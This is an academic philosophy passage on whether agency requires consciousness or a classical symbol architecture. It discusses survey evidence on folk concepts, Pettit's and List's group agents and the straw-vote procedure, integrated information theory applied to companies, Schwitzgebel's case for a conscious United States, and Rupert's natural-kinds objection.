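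Ordinary people may not even have the concept of experience that the phenomenal requirement uses. In an experiment Sytsma and Machery published in 2010, people without training in philosophy tended to agree that a simple robot saw red (5.15 out of 7) but not that it felt pain (2.54). Philosophers tended to deny both, presumably because they think seeing red involves experience, as pain does. Critics replied that "seeing red" might mean only telling red things from others. But the ratings hardly changed when Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir later asked whether the robot *experienced* red. Reuter adds that "consciousness", in the relevant sense, is not an everyday word. In a large database of conversations with children, the children used such a word once and "hurt" 4,348 times.

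If most people don't have the concept, they can't be applying it whenever they recognise an agent. This helps Pettit against anyone who says the phenomenal requirement is part of what the word "agent" means, but not against someone who thinks agency depends on consciousness as gold depends on its atomic structure, since people recognised gold without having the concept of a proton.

### What people would take back

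We can learn more about a concept from what people would take back after a discovery than from what they say in passing. You might remember an old friend running to catch a train. If you learned that someone had always controlled her remotely, like the robot run by Martian scientists, you would probably decide that she had never wanted to catch it. If you learned instead that her brain uses maps rather than sentences, you would probably still think that she ran because she wanted to catch the train. So our concept of agency seems to require that an agent's behaviour comes from its own states, but not that those states have a classical architecture.

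The third discovery is that she has never experienced anything. Many people would be horrified and doubt that she had ever been fond of them. It is harder to predict whether they would also deny that she wanted to catch the train. The surveys about God and companies don't settle this, because both differ from people in many other ways. Sytsma and Machery recommend comparing individuals that behave alike, such as a person and a robot doing the same task, but they admit that people may still imagine other differences between the two.

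We would learn only about the concept, even from a clear answer. Reuter and Sytsma asked people in 2020 about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. About 70% said he has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, although most philosophers and pain scientists think a pain has to be felt. The specialists could be right about pain even if the survey describes the everyday concept correctly. Similarly, wanting could depend on consciousness even if most people would say the friend wanted to catch her train, but showing this would take an argument about wanting itself.

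## Corporations and other group agents

Pettit has a particular reason to resist both requirements, since he says that either one would rule out the group agents his 2009 paper defends. A company has no brain in which to store inner sentences, and few people think it can feel pain. If he is right, anyone who accepts either requirement has to deny that a company can act.

A group agent needs representations and goals that belong to the group as a whole, and most collections of people don't have them. The shoppers in a supermarket have no common goal. Two friends carrying a piano downstairs share a goal, but List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, points out that we can explain what they do by each friend's own intentions. List argues that some groups do have their own representations and goals. His evidence is that economists predict what firms will do by treating them as agents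 with beliefs and preferences. In his view, we should accept that the things our best theories refer to exist, unless we have a reason not to.

### Three people and a budget

Pettit's main argument is that a group can't act sensibly if it simply adopts whatever most of its members think about each question. Suppose A, B and C govern together and have to decide about taxes, defence and other spending. They agree that the budget must balance, so they can increase both kinds of spending only if they also increase taxes.

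| | Increase taxes? | Increase defence spending? | Increase other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. Each of these positions is consistent, but the majority position isn't. A government that followed it would order ships and hire teachers without the money to pay for them.

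List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. When questions are logically connected, no voting method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts their votes equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

Pettit's solution is the straw-vote procedure, which gives up the last of these conditions.

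1. The members vote on the first question and record the result.
2. On each later question they take a straw vote, and check whether the majority view is consistent with what they have already recorded.
3. If it is, they record it.
4. If it isn't, they discuss which of the conflicting judgements to give up, vote on that, and record the revised set.

In the example, the members first vote against higher taxes and for more defence spending. In a straw vote, they then favour more of the other spending too, which is inconsistent with their earlier votes. They could refuse that increase, reverse their decision on defence, or accept higher taxes. Suppose they decide that both kinds of spending are essential and agree to raise taxes. The group now favours higher taxes, although two of its three members voted against them when they considered that question alone.

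A group can even reach a judgement that every member rejects. Three people might agree to hire anyone who teaches well, writes well and works well with colleagues, and to settle each point by majority vote. If each thinks the candidate fails on only one point, and it is a different point for each of them, she wins every vote two to one and gets the job, although none of them thinks she is qualified.

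Pettit concludes that such groups have attitudes of their own. Asking A, B and C what they each think about taxes would give the wrong answer about the government's position. The government also seems to pass his three tests for agency. It can revise its plans if revenue falls, and it can do the same for many other sorts of problem. Different combinations of votes, or even different members, could sustain the same policy, so no single mechanism accounts for it.

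Members can manipulate the procedure, however. If A foresees that the procedure will lead to higher taxes, he can pretend to oppose more defence spending. The majority will then be against higher taxes, against more defence spending and for more of the other spending, which is consistent, so nobody will reopen the question of taxes. Officials will still collect taxes and sign contracts on the basis of the resulting policy, even though it may seem to express A's cunning more than any judgement of the group's. On the functional account, the group's position must guide what the group does, but the members need not have reached it sincerely.

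### The minutes as a symbol system

Pettit's claim that either requirement would rule out group agents is doubtful in the case of classical computation. Suppose a government's minutes contain the sentences "We will increase defence spending", "We will increase other spending" and "If we do both, we will increase taxes". A clerk, following instructions for deriving new sentences from old ones by their form, derives "We will increase taxes". He then finds "We will not increase taxes" on an earlier page and rings a bell. He could do all this by matching shapes, without knowing the language, like Searle in the Chinese room. The sentences have meaningful parts, and the clerk's rules operate on how those parts are arranged, as a classical architecture requires.

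The next stage is less clearly classical. When the bell rings, the members have to choose which judgement to give up, and they can't do this by applying a rule about the form of sentences. They read the minutes and think about ships and schools. If Fodor is right about people, this thinking is also computation over symbols, but it happens in three separate heads and in an inner code different from the language of the minutes. The government is therefore much like the Smallville agents, whose files contain English sentences that a language model has to interpret. It has a classical memory and does some classical reasoning. Whether that meets the requirement depends on how strictly we apply it.

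Other groups might fail the requirement. A search party looking for a lost hiker might share a map, with a pin where someone last saw the hiker. Volunteers cross off each square they have searched, then go to the unsearched square nearest the pin. When a farmer reports a new sighting, the coordinator moves the pin and the whole search shifts. The map guides what dozens of people do, but it isn't a set of sentences. It seems odd that the government should be an agent and the search party not, just because they keep their records differently.

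### Whether it is like anything to be a company

Conscious experience is a more serious obstacle. List distinguishes it from awareness, which he thinks groups clearly can have. For example, the FBI is aware of a fact about a case if it can use the fact in its investigation and report it. List says that his university also has something like sleep, since during vacations its offices close, its email servers send automatic replies, and it becomes active only in an emergency. None of this shows that groups have conscious experience.

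Whether a company has experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is right. If consciousness requires a living brain, no company is conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it has a central exchange that collects information from specialised processes and makes it available to the rest of the system. A well-run company might have such an exchange. List thinks this theory explains awareness better than it explains experience. He relies instead on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which says that a system's degree of consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi).

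To find Φ, we compare different ways of dividing a system into two parts and ask how much each part's next state depends on the other part. Φ measures this dependence for the division where it is weakest, with an adjustment for the size of the parts.

- If each switch reverses its own position every second, neither depends on the other, so Φ is 0.
- If each switch copies the other's position, then knowing where one switch is now tells us nothing about where it will be next. That is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, and in the simplified version of the theory that List uses, Φ is 1 + 1 = 2.
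- If we put two of these copying pairs side by side without connecting them, Φ for all four switches is 0, because we can divide the system between the pairs.

Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to produce no consciousness, and its parts work more independently. When researchers stimulate the cortex of a conscious person with a magnetic pulse, a complex pattern of activity spreads widely. In someone who has lost consciousness, the response stays local or becomes simple and uniform.

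List gives three reasons to think that Φ is low in companies and other existing groups. Their departments are fairly self-contained, like the separate pairs of switches. Even in a central body such as a board of directors, if some members began to act at random, the others would carry on in a fairly orderly way. And most of the information processing in a company happens inside people's heads, not between them. List concludes that a company's Φ is far lower than that of a mouse's brain. His argument requires only that consciousness needs a high Φ, not that a high Φ is enough, so it avoids an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described a system that would have a very high Φ but do only routine calculation.

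These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has calculated Φ for a company or a mouse. The point about random board members is also weaker than it looks, since people often keep functioning in an orderly way after losing part of their brain. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that groups could, in principle, integrate enough information to be conscious. List accepts this for science-fiction cases, but his argument concerns existing groups, and a single unconscious group agent would refute the phenomenal requirement.

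Tononi's theory also contains an exclusion postulate, which says that when one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. People presumably have a higher Φ than the companies they work for, so the companies would not be conscious. But the postulate has a strange consequence in a case Block imagined, where ships the size of elementary particles, piloted by tiny people, gradually replace the matter in your body. If each of these people had a higher Φ than your brain, you would stop being conscious, even if your brain went on working as before.

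### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, reaches the opposite conclusion from List. He addresses materialists, who think that everything, including the mind, is physical.

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if they were physically very different. Schwitzgebel imagines some whose heads contain millions of insects in place of neurons.
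3. The most plausible physical explanation of why all these beings are conscious is that they process a great deal of information and respond to their surroundings in flexible, goal-directed ways.
4. The United States does this too. Its people exchange vast amounts of information, it pursues goals, and it issues reports about itself and criticisms of itself.
5. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

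Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, left open whether we should accept this conclusion, reject materialism, or look for a good reason to accept materialism without the conclusion.

List replies that the United States is highly integrated only in a looser sense than the one Φ measures. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts Tononi's theory, but other materialists need a different way to resist step 3. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposes a principle meant to rule out consciousness in a group based on what goes on in its members. Schwitzgebel answers in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude all real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details about its members, and that it looks ad hoc. The last complaint seems fair unless Kammerer can support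 the principle with cases that have nothing to do with groups.

Pettit defends a kind of group consciousness in "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018). Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) reports that Pettit wants a kind that is interesting to philosophers but not too "challenging and mysterious", and finds it unclear whether he means experience. If he means what List calls awareness, he can still use group agents as examples of agents without experience in his case against the phenomenal requirement. If he means experience, group agents satisfy the requirement and are no evidence against it.

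### Two ways to argue from unconscious groups

Suppose that List is right and groups have no experience. Pettit's supporters can then argue as follows:

1. Some groups are agents.
2. No existing group is capable of conscious experience.
3. Therefore agency doesn't require the capacity for conscious experience.

Searle's supporters can use the same fact to argue against group agents:

1. Agency requires the capacity for conscious experience.
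2. No existing group is capable of conscious experience.
3. Therefore no existing group is an agent, and groups only simulate agency.

Both arguments are valid, and both would fail if Schwitzgebel's conclusion were true. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on whether we have better reason to believe that some groups are agents or that every agent must be capable of experience. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, whom List quotes, remarks that anyone who defines agency as requiring consciousness has excluded groups before the argument begins. Starting with the functional account also settles the question in advance, by counting some groups as agents.

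List's argument from economics provides only limited independent support for group agents, because a model can predict well without being literally true. Economists might correctly predict that firms will maximise profit, even if no firm has goals, because unprofitable firms go out of business. The straw-vote procedure is better evidence, because it shows how a group forms judgements, notices that they conflict, revises them, and acts on the result.

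According to Silver's *Group Action Without Group Minds*, critics explain this evidence by suggesting that members merely act as if their group made decisions and held views. But unlike actors who pretend to raise taxes on a stage, a government whose members all act as if it had decided to raise taxes does collect more money, and it adjusts its other plans to fit. If something is still missing, it is presumably experience, and then the critics' objection is no stronger than the arguments that agency requires experience. Those arguments have serious gaps, so groups count somewhat against the requirement. Groups don't refute it, though, because someone who already accepts it can deny that they are agents without contradicting anything we know about how they work.

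The case against groups may be stronger for blame than for agency. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that no group bears moral responsibility beyond that of its members. List, by contrast, would hold an oil company responsible for its spills but give it only rights that ultimately serve individuals. He thinks the company's lack of experience supports limiting its rights in this way, since a being that feels nothing has no welfare of its own to protect. Neither view about responsibility settles whether the company acts.

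### Whether the members' consciousness is enough

A middle position between these two arguments is that a group doesn't need experience of its own because its members have it. No company exists without people, so even if agency depends on consciousness, theirs may be enough. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that group agents have only derived intentionality, the kind Searle attributes to words.

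Silver's related view is that groups can act without having minds. Silver replaces the mental states in the standard theory of action with "internal events" that make the agent responsive to reasons. In people, these events are beliefs and desires, and in a group they can be the beliefs and desires of its members. When Amazon bought Whole Foods, for example, analysts looked for companies that fitted Amazon's strategy and directors compared the proposed purchase with that strategy. According to Silver, the purchase was an action that Amazon performed for a reason, although only its employees had thoughts about it.

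This view has the advantage of letting us say that Amazon bought something without first settling whether functionalism about the mind is true. It also gives up the phenomenal requirement as Searle's followers understand it, since the agent is Amazon itself, which feels nothing. Searle's followers could try to save the requirement by saying that an agent must either be conscious or have conscious members.

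It is hard to see how the hiring committee's members could supply the consciousness it lacks. The committee judges that the candidate is qualified, but no member consciously judges this. The members may consciously think that *the committee* has judged her qualified, but that is a different thought, just as I can be conscious that my neighbour believes in ghosts without believing in them myself. So if a judgement must be able to become conscious in whoever makes it, the members' awareness of the committee's judgement doesn't meet that requirement.

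We can also imagine a company that replaces its employees one at a time with machines that have no experience but do the same work. The company goes on honouring its contracts and revising its plans. If it needed conscious members to be an agent, it would stop being one when the last person left, even though it still pursued its goals in the same way. Some people may accept this because they think the contracts would no longer mean anything. But this relies on Searle's view of meaning, and requiring the members to be conscious would then be no easier to defend than requiring the agent itself to be conscious.

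### Whether groups and people share a kind of mind

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, raises a doubt that doesn't depend on consciousness. Pettit and List use words like "belief" for states of both groups and people. Rupert asks whether these states belong to one natural kind, a category useful in scientific explanation, or share only a name, like the two minerals called jade.

Functionalists define a belief by its place in a network of states, which in people includes hopes, fears, memories and dreams. Groups don't date or raise children, and Rupert thinks their networks have little in common with ours. A company may weigh costs and benefits somewhat as a person does when managing a household budget, but this is a small part of human psychology.

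Rupert proposes a test for whether different things belong to the same kind. Physicists begin with an equation for an ideal pendulum, then add a term for friction and another for an outside force. The resulting family of equations describes many other systems, which is good evidence that these systems are all harmonic oscillators. Similarly, if scientists could make their best models of human thought fit companies with only small changes, companies would probably think too. He doubts that scientists could do this without making the models so general that they would fit almost any lasting system.

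One of Rupert's reasons is that intelligent beings do many different things, while the US Supreme Court issues decisions and does little else. A person is also more flexible than any specialised part of her brain, whereas a group is usually less flexible than its members. These differences are real, but Pettit counts his bottle robot as an agent, and it is less flexible than the Supreme Court. Rupert is describing what intelligence requires, which is more than a system needs to be an agent on the functional account.

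Rupert also argues that group beliefs explain nothing that the members' beliefs don't already explain. Suppose every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the defendant is guilty. One wants to follow precedent and another fears a riot. Once we know their reasons, we know why the court decided as it did, and we don't need to add a belief held by the court itself. List and Pettit compare a group and its members to a person and her brain, since we don't stop attributing beliefs to her when we learn what her neurons are doing. Rupert answers that the comparison fails because neurons don't have beliefs. Judges already do, so attributing beliefs to the court adds more states of the same kind.

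This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that courts and judges have the same kind of beliefs. But it doesn't work against someone who accepts Rupert's earlier argument and says that the court's states are of a different kind. On this view, the court has states that represent its circumstances and guide what it does, but a science of human belief wouldn't tell us much about them. Rupert himself allows that such states could be important to social science. They are all the functional account needs, because it defines an agent by what its representations and goals do and doesn't require them to belong to the same natural kind as ours.
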